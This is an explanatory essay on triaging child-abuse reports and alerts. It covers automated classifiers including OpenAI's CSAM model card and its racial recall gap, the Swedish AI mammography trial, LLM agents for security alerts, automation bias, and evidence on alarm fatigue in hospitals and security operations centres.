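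Supporters of ranking can reply that other reports contain some of the missing facts. Suppose two reports look the same when they arrive, each concerning one old image. The email address in the first also appears in a report from another platform, where the same person was asking a child for pictures. The second matches no other report. A detective would then know which to open first.

Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres*, tested this idea on network alerts. Their software links consecutive alerts that share a username or IP address and occur close enough together. Linked alerts form a group, which an analyst can examine as one event. For example, repeated failed password guesses are far more worrying if the same user then logs in from a suspicious location.

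In a set of 2.66 million alerts, an average of 82% of the alerts in each group that captured an attack belonged to the same step of that attack, compared with 30% when alerts were grouped by time alone. Most of that difference came from one type of attack, which produced far more groups than any other. Without it, the figures were 99.9% and 95.7%. The researchers also set different time limits for different attacks, which an analyst couldn't do without already knowing what kind of attack was under way.

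Abuse reports would need much longer time limits, since two reports about one person may arrive years apart. They would also need protection against false links. Eckhoff and colleagues warn that the address of a proxy server, which many users share, can link unrelated alerts, and they suggest excluding such addresses. Similarly, the hash of a viral meme would link abuse reports about thousands of strangers. An IP address without a port number could link a suspect to a neighbor with the same internet provider, and a report about a hacked account could link the evidence to the victim of the hack.

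NCMEC is well placed to make these links because it receives reports from every platform, and its analysts already search for earlier reports about the same person. But they can only link reports using the details platforms send. An alert without a username or an address stays unlinked in Eckhoff's system, and so would the many reports that Grindr and X.AI sent without usable details. Ranking therefore depends on platforms first including those details in their reports.

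Better reports still wouldn't reveal an offender whom nobody has reported before. KIRAT can give some weight to access to children or a worrying conversation, if the police know about them. But an abuser with no criminal record who uploads one old picture under a false name will probably rank near the bottom, and officers may never reach that report.

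## The case for letting software make the first decision

In a ranked queue, the reports at the bottom go unread because officers run out of time, not because anyone has decided they are worthless. Software could make that decision instead. It would score each report, close those below a low threshold and send those above a high one to an urgent queue. People would review the urgent reports and the uncertain ones in between.

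Platforms already let software make the first decision on uploads, because there are too many for people to review. Amazon, for example, scanned billions of items in a year. When a scanner doesn't flag a file, software has in effect closed the case. The disagreement is about whether software should also close flagged files before a moderator sees them, or reports before an analyst or a detective does.

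There is a good case for letting software decide first, because it can get through a backlog quickly and spares people from looking at abuse. It also applies the same rule at the end of a long shift as at the start, so someone can test the rule and correct it, which isn't possible when an officer closes a report on instinct.

### What closing low scores costs

The risk depends on how common abuse is among the items that the software scores. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-flag rate *f*, the share of closed items that are true cases is

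*b*(1 − *r*) / (*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)).

In the earlier example of a million uploads, the classifier left about 998,910 files unflagged, and ten of them, or about one in 100,000, were abusive. If a hotline used the same classifier on 1,000 reports, half of them real, it would close about 550, and 50 of those, or one in eleven, would concern real abuse. Each closure is much riskier at the hotline, even though the classifier is equally accurate, because platforms have already screened out most of the harmless files before a report arrives.

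The low figure for uploads is also weak evidence that closing files is safe, because a program that flagged nothing would close all million files and be right about 99.99% of them. We also need to know the software's recall, and measuring that means finding the abusive files it missed.

### OpenAI's image classifier

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with more public evidence than any earlier one. It gives a main score and a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. It came with a model card, which describes the model's training, test results and known weaknesses. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and has built the classifier into its own review tool, Coop, so it has an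 interest in the classifier's success.

Such a model is hard to train because possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that working with NCMEC enabled OpenAI to train and evaluate the model on access-controlled data from past cases.

In the model card, OpenAI (2026) separates offline evaluation, which uses labeled images kept out of training, from online evaluation, which uses real traffic. The same model can have much lower precision online, because abusive images are usually far rarer in real traffic than in a test set.

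The result that matters most for reviewers' workload comes from images that users uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged *N* images, *T* of them abusive, its precision was *T*/*N*. The new one flags 0.52*N* and still finds about *T*, so its precision is

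*T* / (0.52*N*) ≈ 1.9 × *T*/*N*.

That fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. It also means that at most about 52% of the old tool's flags were right, because otherwise more than 100% of the new tool's would be. But the ratio doesn't show how many wrong flags remain. If one in five of the old flags was right, 1,000 flags become 520, with the same 200 abusive images among them, and reviewers see 1.6 wrong flags for every right one. If only one in twenty was right, they still see more than nine wrong flags for every right one.

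The two tools found the same number of abusive images, but both may miss many others. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) also notes that the saving in human reviews may differ elsewhere, because the uploads came from ChatGPT.

Three companies tested the classifier early, and each measured something different. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children.

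For material that isn't on any hash list, 72% is a good result. It supports putting high-scoring images at the front of the queue, but not reporting them without human review, because more than a quarter of those reports might have been wrong (though some of the unconfirmed images may have been CSAM that was already known). Only SafetyKit's figure reflects missed cases, and it covers only drawings and animations.

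OpenAI says that a score can't establish that an image is abusive and that experts need to review it. The company gives access only to organizations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Their review also spares police some of the warrants they would need for unviewed files. But these safeguards apply only to flagged images, so a person may never see an image that scores below the threshold.

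In the model card, ROOST says that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. The weakness on the youngest children is especially worrying because a toddler can't report abuse, so an image may be the only way anyone finds out.

### Unequal recall

The largest gap Rodriguez and colleagues found in the model card concerns race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

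The classifier would miss 387 of every 1,000 abusive images of children tagged as Black, compared with 97 to 155 per 1,000 in the other groups, making images of Black children two and a half to four times as likely to be missed.

A platform that looked only at overall recall would miss this. If one in ten abusive images showed a Black child and recall was 87% for everyone else, overall recall would still be about 84%.

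In a ranked queue, an image with too low a score waits longer, but a reviewer may still reach it on a quiet day, or a second report may move it up. Neither can happen if software closes the image before anyone sees it. On a platform, a missed image may also produce no report, in which case NCMEC can't connect it with other reports about the same person. Later classifiers can then repeat the error, because developers train them on confirmed cases, and images that nobody reviews don't become confirmed cases.

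The figures don't show what causes the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that OpenAI depends on datasets from other organizations, and that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance. They also say the gap is a concern only if the test images are true to life. Still, a gap of at least 23 percentage points is too large to ignore while someone investigates the cause.

A platform could lower the threshold for every image, which would catch more of the images now missed, but it would also produce more wrong flags and reduce the 48% saving. Lowering the threshold only for images of Black children would require another model to guess the child's race, and that model would make errors too. In the short term, it is probably better not to close a file on the image score alone when there are already other reasons to suspect the account, though this wouldn't help a child whose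 abuser has raised no other suspicion.

### The missing figures for other classifiers

OpenAI's classifier may be no worse than its competitors in this respect, but we can't tell because their makers don't publish comparable figures. Seven months before the release, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that "no one can say how well those algorithms work". They counted fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM and found that platforms that disclose their supplier overwhelmingly name Google or Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit.

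Some classifiers learn from confirmed CSAM. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, so their developers never have to handle illegal images. This method misses abusive images that don't match what its two parts look for. François and colleagues say that an engineer choosing a product typically can't find out which method it uses, let alone how often it fails. Teams then set thresholds wrongly, assign reviewers to the wrong material or give up on the tool.

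Developers have two reasons for not publishing their error rates. The first is that revealing weaknesses might help offenders. François and colleagues answer that offenders probe for weaknesses anyway, and that a platform should have several layers of defense. Average error rates are also of limited use to an offender, because they don't show whether a particular file would get through. The second reason is that, without a shared test, the first company to publish looks bad beside competitors that have published nothing.

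To solve the second problem, they propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC or the IWF keep a set of verified images on a closed server. Developers would submit their models and receive error rates by type of material and demographic group, without holding the images. François is ROOST's founding president and a coauthor is its technology chief, so the proposal comes partly from an organization that distributes such tools. It is still sensible because it would let a platform compare recall between products, though each platform would have to measure precision on its own traffic.

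### The Swedish mammography trial

Even a good benchmark wouldn't show what happens to the cases that software gives low priority. The strongest evidence on this comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., The Lancet, 2026) reported the full results of a trial with about 106,000 women.

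The researchers randomly assigned each woman to standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They are the closest medical equivalent of a missed case in triage.

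| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interim results had already shown that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. It could hardly have fallen by more than half, because one radiologist still read every scan. False alarms did not increase.

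The 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference of 11 or more cancers about 40% of the time. So the trial doesn't show that AI support prevented missed cancers, but its results make a large increase in them unlikely.

The rise in the share found at screening also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have turned up at the next screening, and some may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial also can't separate the benefit of assigning readers by score from the benefit of the marks on the scans.

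The software never closed a case, which is the most important detail for abuse reports. When a woman's scan scored low, one radiologist read it instead of two. The trial is therefore good evidence for giving low-scoring items one quick look and high-scoring items more attention, but it provides little evidence about leaving low-scoring items unreviewed.

### Why nobody can yet repeat the trial with abuse reports

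The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because a growing tumor usually causes symptoms, the woman sees a doctor, and the hospital records the diagnosis. But a child may tell nobody for years after software closes a report about their abuser. If police do arrest the abuser, they may have no reason to check for the closed report.

Hotlines could imitate part of this. The equivalent of an interval cancer would be a closed report whose subject is later arrested or appears in a new report from another platform. NCMEC could search for such matches only if platforms had supplied an account name or an address and police told it about arrests, which most agencies haven't done. The search would also undercount missed cases, since an abuser who is never caught would look the same as a harmless user.

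Sample size is another obstacle. The standard group in Sweden had 355 cancers among roughly 53,000 women. In Amazon's scan of training data, at most about two items in a million were CSAM. At that rate, each group in a similar trial would need almost 180 million files to contain 355 true cases, and someone would have to establish what the unflagged files showed. A trial that used reports would be far smaller because true cases are much more common among reports.

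Random assignment is feasible, at least for the order and depth of review. A hotline could randomly select half of its low-scoring reports for a quick look by an analyst and handle the rest as usual, without withholding anything from the police. The results of such a trial would go out of date faster than Sweden's, because offenders, unlike tumors, adapt to screening, and new image generators change what a classifier has to recognize.

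### AI agents that investigate alerts

A classifier can use only the information it is given, and many abuse reports contain too little for it to make a decision. In computer security, researchers are testing AI agents that address this problem by looking for more evidence before deciding. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested one on an alert that contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour" in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*.

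Their system calls a large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots) several times, with a different task each time:

1. A fixed database query summarizes the network traffic around the time of the alert.
2. The model, as investigator, chooses up to four further queries from a prepared list. It can complete one query of its own, and it picks keywords to search for in the text logs.
3. The model summarizes the evidence in a second call.
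4. In a third call, it sees only that summary and returns one of four verdicts: malicious, benign, uncertain or in need of further investigation.

The last verdict sends the case back to the investigator, but only once, because the researchers limited the loop to two rounds.

Researchers tested four small models on logs from a simulated network, using one 30-minute period during an attack and another when nothing was wrong. The models' verdicts were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it. A hundred runs with the paid models cost less than $10, or under ten cents per investigation.

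This evidence is encouraging but narrow. Running a model many times on the same logs shows whether its answer is stable, not whether it can handle different attacks. A test with one attack and one quiet period is also weak evidence of how a model would perform on a real queue, where most alerts are false and even a small error rate produces many mistakes. However, the four models were cheap, and much more capable models are now available.

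Two features of the design would suit abuse reports. The agent gathers evidence before it judges, which for a CyberTipline report would mean searching earlier reports for the same email address or username. It can also answer "uncertain" instead of guessing, so a hotline could send those cases to a person. But a "benign" verdict ends the investigation, and closing an abuse report is the decision that needs the most evidence. An agent may find nothing despite searching well, or because the platform supplied nothing to search for.

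Police could also let an agent gather evidence without letting it close anything. OpenAI is offering child-safety units a tool that reviews long chat logs and the records that companies hand over under legal orders. It suggests connections, builds timelines and links each finding to the source material, according to Newsroom America. This could save a lot of time for a detective who spends days reading chats, but there is still a danger that the detective will stop reading them.

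### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable program tend to accept its answer even when they have evidence against it. Psychologists call this automation bias, and it is a risk wherever a person is supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students using the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out. Students without it missed about 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same working instruments. For triage, this suggests that a low score could make a reviewer overlook something they would otherwise have noticed.

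Experienced radiologists also follow wrong suggestions from software, though less often than inexperienced ones. For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

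These experiments measure what happens when software is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. The Swedish trial measured the combined effect in ordinary practice, and AI support didn't lead to noticeably more missed cancers. Radiologists in the trial may well have deferred to some wrong scores, but if they did, the software's help in other cases seems to have made up for it. A classifier that misses 39% of the abusive images in one group would give its reviewers many more chances to defer to a mistake.

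The most direct remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the score. Microsoft's experts did this when they chose the most urgent security incidents without knowing how the system had ranked them. This adds almost no work for a single picture. The order of the queue can also reveal the score, so a supervisor would have to mix some low-scoring items among the high ones.

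Hiding the software's answer is impractical for a chat log of thousands of messages, because the software is meant to spare the detective from reading them all. It could instead quote the messages that suggest abuse and those that suggest an innocent explanation, link to each, and let the detective decide. The detective could open the links and read the surrounding messages, but would still miss a message that the software had overlooked.

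The usual recommendation is to train reviewers. In its guide for developers, OpenAI advises companies to make sure that reviewers understand the limits of any automated system. General warnings may not be enough, given how often the experienced radiologists went along with wrong suggestions. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy or overall performance. A hotline that judged its analysts only by how many reports they closed would encourage these errors, because agreeing with the software is the fastest way to close a report.

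Supervisors can also measure deference directly by occasionally attaching a wrong score to a report whose outcome they already know and seeing whether the reviewer overrules it. They should correct the score before anyone acts on it, and use only reports the reviewer would have to examine anyway, so that the test doesn't expose anyone to extra abusive material.

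## Whether false alarms make people miss real cases

How false reports affect reviewers is part of deciding whether to report everything, cut reports at the source, rank them or let software close some. False reports take time to close even if an officer judges the thousandth report as carefully as the first. If they also make the officer worse at recognizing real cases, removing them improves the review of the remaining reports.

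False alarms can cause missed cases by using up reviewers' time, by leading reviewers to distrust the alarm, and by making real cases rare among the reports they review. Reviewers who rarely see a real case may overlook one even when they look directly at it.

The share of real cases that reviewers find is the share they examine multiplied by the share they recognize among those examined. Reviewers examine a smaller share when they are short of time, and they recognize a smaller share when real cases are rare. Distrust can lower both shares, because a reviewer who expects junk may skip a report or only glance at it. Most studies measure only one of the two.

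### Nurses on camera

The most direct evidence on distrust comes from a children's hospital in Philadelphia. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in the rooms of 40 patients for a total of 210 hours. Reviewers watched the recordings and judged whether each alarm had called for action. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% of those in intensive care had called for action, compared with only 1% of those on the general ward.

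The researchers timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a window, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared each response time with the number of needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, slowest quarter took at least | Ward, median response | Ward, slowest quarter took at least |
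|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long after 80 or more needless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median changed little, but after 80 or more needless alarms, a quarter of responses took almost an hour or more. Ward nurses seem to have answered many of these alarms as usual and left others for a very long time. The ward had only 58 alarms in this group, probably from very few children, so one unusual afternoon could have shaped the result.

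Distrust of the alarms could explain these delays, but so could a heavy workload. A nurse who is busy with another sick child arrives late regardless of earlier false alarms. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and they presented the study as exploratory.

The team then ran a larger study, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time, the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly nurses responded, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Response times varied instead with how many patients each nurse had and how long the nurse had been working, which suggests that workload and tiredness affected them more than distrust of a particular monitor did.

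HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' suggestion that chronic alarm fatigue may matter more than short-term exposure. They may be right, but comparing these nurses with one another could hardly show it, because they all worked with the same kind of monitors. To test the idea, the researchers would need nurses who had spent years with reliable alarms, and few hospitals have them.

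The nurses typically took 10.4 minutes to respond, but only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or about one in 235, needed action. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that none of the slow responses put a child in danger, and one of the researchers said that the nurses' intuition had been correct. A slow response isn't necessarily a mistake, since a nurse who knows the patient may have good reason to finish another task first. A study that measures only response time counts that judgment as fatigue.

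### Repeated reminders

Doctors also get on-screen alerts when they open a patient's record, such as a reminder that a vaccine is due. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analyzed almost 1.3 million such reminders and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These went to 112 clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years.

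Researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. The first was overload, in which people get more information than they can sort through. The second was desensitization, in which people respond less and less to the same message as it loses its novelty.

The results mostly favored overload. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also 10% less likely to accept a reminder for every five-point rise in the percentage that repeated an earlier reminder about the same patient. But when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over the following months, as desensitization would predict. (An earlier study that they cite did find a decline. Doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.)

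A 30% drop is large enough for an extra reminder to do more harm than good. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, which is close to the average in the study. That comes to 0.6 accepted reminders per visit. If a fourth reminder cut the acceptance rate by 30%, to 14%, the clinician would accept only 0.56 per visit and would also spend time reading the extra reminder.

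This calculation assumes that the extra reminders caused the drop. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, and those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were also almost twice as likely to accept the reminders, which is hard to explain by simple overload. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, although an annual total is a crude measure of how rushed someone is on a particular day.

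Acceptance rates also don't measure good judgment. A doctor who dismisses the same vaccine reminder for the third time may know that the patient has refused the vaccine. Ancker and colleagues couldn't practically check more than a million messages one by one, so they used repetition as a rough sign that a reminder was uninformative. Their study shows that people stop acting on repeated messages, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

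### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

In the laboratory, where experimenters can control how often an alarm is right, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly to a warning when it was less likely to be true. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry-wolf effect.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted students' work with alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real, so when a quarter were real, they answered roughly a quarter of all the alarms.

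This habit makes people miss real alarms when they can't tell which ones are real. If 25 of 100 alarms are real and someone answers 25 at random, they will catch only about six of the real ones. They would do better to answer every alarm if they have time, or otherwise to look for any clue that separates real alarms from false ones.

Students in an experiment lose very little by ignoring an alarm, so they may do so more readily than a nurse or a detective would. Professionals also have information beyond the alarm's past accuracy. Still, the experiments show that unreliability alone can reduce responses, whereas the hospital studies could not separate its effect from that of workload.

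### Rare targets

Someone who trusts the alarm and has plenty of time can still miss a real case because real cases are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

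When tools were rarest, participants gave up on a picture in less time than they typically needed to find one. They had learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and began to give it too early. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were slips of the hand. When they let people correct their last answer, rarity no longer increased the number of misses. But Wolfe's group later found that corrections didn't remove the effect when people searched images of luggage, a harder task.

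Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the second session was a test, which may have made them more careful, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

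In a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, newly trained American airport screeners likewise found more threats in simulated bags when half of the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. The screeners also did better on a set with few threats if they had just worked through a set with many and received feedback. This suggests that people can partly recover from the effect of rare threats without any change in their real work.

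An earlier study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant change in radiologists' accuracy when the share of abnormal images varied between 2% and 28%. They measured accuracy by how well radiologists ranked abnormal images above normal ones, much like the AUROC in the security studies. Radiologists who become more reluctant to call an image abnormal can miss more cases while ranking the images just as well, so the two sets of results are compatible.

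The laboratory effect is large, but a shortage of time can make people miss many more cases. When tools appeared in one picture in a hundred instead of one in two, participants found a tool that was present about 75% as often. If a police unit had just enough time to examine all its reports, and harmless ones then diluted the real ones to the same degree, it would have fifty times as many reports and could examine only 2% of them. Even perfectly alert officers would miss nearly every real case unless they had some way to choose which reports to examine.

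### Deaths and the quality of the evidence

The most frequently quoted figures on whether slow responses to alarms harm patients come from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. In 2013 it issued a warning about 98 alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of which ended in death (Fleischman, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019, *Emergency department monitor alarms rarely change clinical management*). Thirteen others left a patient with permanent loss of function, and five led to extra care or a longer stay. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor.

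Hospitals reported these events voluntarily, so the real number could be far higher. The high proportion of deaths suggests that hospitals mainly reported the worst outcomes. Without a comparison group, the count can't show whether patients in noisier units died more often, or how many patients survived because a sensitive monitor alerted someone. Investigators decided afterward what had contributed to each death, and fatigue would have been an obvious explanation when they found a long list of unanswered alarms. Other contributing factors included alarms that staff had switched off or couldn't hear.

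Fleischman and colleagues had an observer record alarms during 53 hours of ordinary work in a busy emergency department. Of the 1,049 alarms, about three-quarters correctly described the patient's condition, but only eight changed anyone's treatment. Staff showed no visible response to almost two-thirds of all the alarms. Every alarm for a stopped heart or another immediately critical condition was false. The observer told staff about any unnoticed alarm that might matter, so the study couldn't show what would have happened otherwise.

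In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on hospital monitor alarms published from 1980 to early 2015. They found 24 observational studies, only four of which met their standard for a lower risk of bias. Between 64% and more than 99% of alarms needed no action, depending on the hospital and the unit. Nine studies examined nurses' responses, but only two tested whether more alarms led to slower responses.

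One of the two was the first Philadelphia study. The other, on an adult surgical ward, found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, a difference of only 12 seconds. It found no link between response time and the number of false alarms. This pattern fits a shortage of time better than lost trust, because true alarms take up nurses' attention too.

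The review concluded that evidence for alarm fatigue was "emerging" and that the case for making it a national priority rested largely on anecdotes, event databases and small studies. The larger Philadelphia study, with its null result, came out a year later.

Fewer alarms don't always make patients safer. In a randomized trial in the same review, lowering the limit for a low-oxygen alarm from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but 6% of patients had low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% under the 90% limit. Any gain in nurses' attention was too small to make up for the lost warnings.

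More recent reviews have added many studies but haven't settled the question of cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, and 30 of those studies found mainly negative effects, including staff ignoring alarms or deliberately disabling them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those with fewer than ten. According to the review, self-reports collected at a single point in time can't establish that the alerts were responsible.

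Self-reports can also understate alert fatigue, because people who have stopped paying attention to alerts may not feel tired of them. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said that staff didn't rely on the system's alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Security analysts

Security operations centers (SOCs) get even more alerts than hospitals, and a much smaller share of them concern a real emergency. Yang (2024) studied 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing center. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about one in 10,000 daily alerts there was linked to a true attack. Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets when one search in a hundred contained a target, but we can't assume that the same trend continues to one in 10,000, because analysts group and filter alerts before they look at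 them.

*99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), is the best-known study of how analysts see security alerts. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centers, mostly in Britain. They recruited through senior managers, so the sample wasn't random. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed.

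The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers learned that most of these alarms were correct but had innocent causes, which one participant called "benign triggers". For example, a tool may correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, which the company already knows about and has accepted. In another case, an online shop sold a folding table under the name "drop table". Those words are also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC couldn't switch the alarm off because it still needed to catch real attacks that use the command.

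A better detector wouldn't remove these alarms, just as it wouldn't remove reports of viral memes. To judge them, analysts need to know about the company, as a nurse needs to know about the patient. The interviews also showed that analysts who monitor other companies' networks pass on doubtful alarms because they fear looking incompetent or incurring fines, much as platforms report a picture of an adult who might be 17.

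Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new tool had detected the attackers' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main security operations center in Minneapolis, which took no action. The researchers suggest that the staff may have been skeptical of the tool, which is plausible. But one case can't show how many similar alarms the same team had been right to ignore, or whether distrust, workload or poor communication caused this mistake.

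Analysts who see mostly false alarms can still judge well. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center (SOC) real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. In this they resemble the detectives who described triage as an art, and the result suggests that a judgment can be sound even when the person making it can't explain it. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many attacks the employees missed, and they may have taken more care than usual because researchers were watching.

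Most of the security literature is about remedies. A 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues in *ACM Computing Surveys* organizes the field by whether software replaces analysts, assists them or works alongside them. Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 87 core studies and found that only a few had evidence from working security operations centers (SOCs). They define alert fatigue as too many alerts left without a decision, too many false positives, or a fall in analysts' accuracy during a shift. Two SOCs could therefore both have alert fatigue but have different problems. The survey's evidence for the fall in accuracy, the closest of the three to a lapse in vigilance, comes from what analysts and practitioners say about their own work.

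### The alerts that analysts "ignore"

Articles about alert fatigue often say that analysts ignore 62% or 67% of their alerts. Eckhoff and colleagues, for instance, attribute the 62% figure to "one study". They cite a short item in MSSP Alert's *MSSP Market News* (2024), a trade publication, which took the number from a survey by Vectra AI, a company that sells threat-detection software.

The 67% figure comes from a survey, Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), in which analysts said they were unable to deal with that share of alerts. InfoTrust's *Vectra 2023 State of Threat Detection Report* reworded this as "67% of security alerts are ignored". Vectra AI's *Research Reveals Growing Distrust for Threat Detection Tools* (2024) describes alerts "going unaddressed due to time constraints and insufficient tool support".

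Ignoring an alert suggests distrust or carelessness, while being unable to get to it means there wasn't enough time. The two surveys' averages also look more like a shortage of time. In 2023, SOCs received 4,484 alerts a day and dealt with 33% of them, or about 1,480. In 2024 they received 3,832 and dealt with 38%, or about 1,460. If these averages are roughly right, analysts handled about the same number of alerts in both years, and the backlog shrank only because fewer alerts came in.

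They may not be right, since both surveys asked people to estimate and neither counted alerts in a SOC. For the 2023 report, a market research firm questioned a large sample of 2,000 analysts, but Vectra commissioned it and benefits if companies believe their current tools are failing. Analysts said 83% of their alerts were false positives, but they can't have known this about the two-thirds they never got to. The survey found that 97% worried about missing an attack, but not how many had missed one.

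### How far this applies to abuse reports

Findings from hospitals and SOCs about shortage of time apply almost directly to child abuse reports, because a detective with 2,000 reports a year will leave many unexamined, however alert and trusting. The findings are a less reliable guide to the other two mechanisms, which depend on what reviewers see and learn.

A nurse who answers an alarm finds out within seconds whether the patient needs help, so even a skeptical nurse can correct a wrong impression. An officer can see immediately when a report is only a meme, but seldom learns whether a closed report would have led to an abuser. Over the years, officers see many junk reports and learn almost nothing about the real cases they closed by mistake, so they could come to distrust reports far more than is justified.

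When distrust does develop, it may be directed at the sender, as when most American task forces declined Meta's tips. Their refusal is stronger evidence of lost trust than anything in the response-time studies, although the police units chose it deliberately rather than gradually losing attention. A platform's careless reporting can therefore make police less likely to help a child whose case appears in one of its better reports.

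The effect of rarity depends on where in the process a person works. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, so they would have little reason to expect a flag to be wrong. Amazon's staff would have had much more reason, since they found CSAM in only 0.4% of the flagged training data they reviewed. If they missed 30% of it, as Wolfe's participants did when targets appeared 1% of the time, the data contained about 6,250 abusive files, of which they found 4,376 and dismissed almost 1,900 as false positives.

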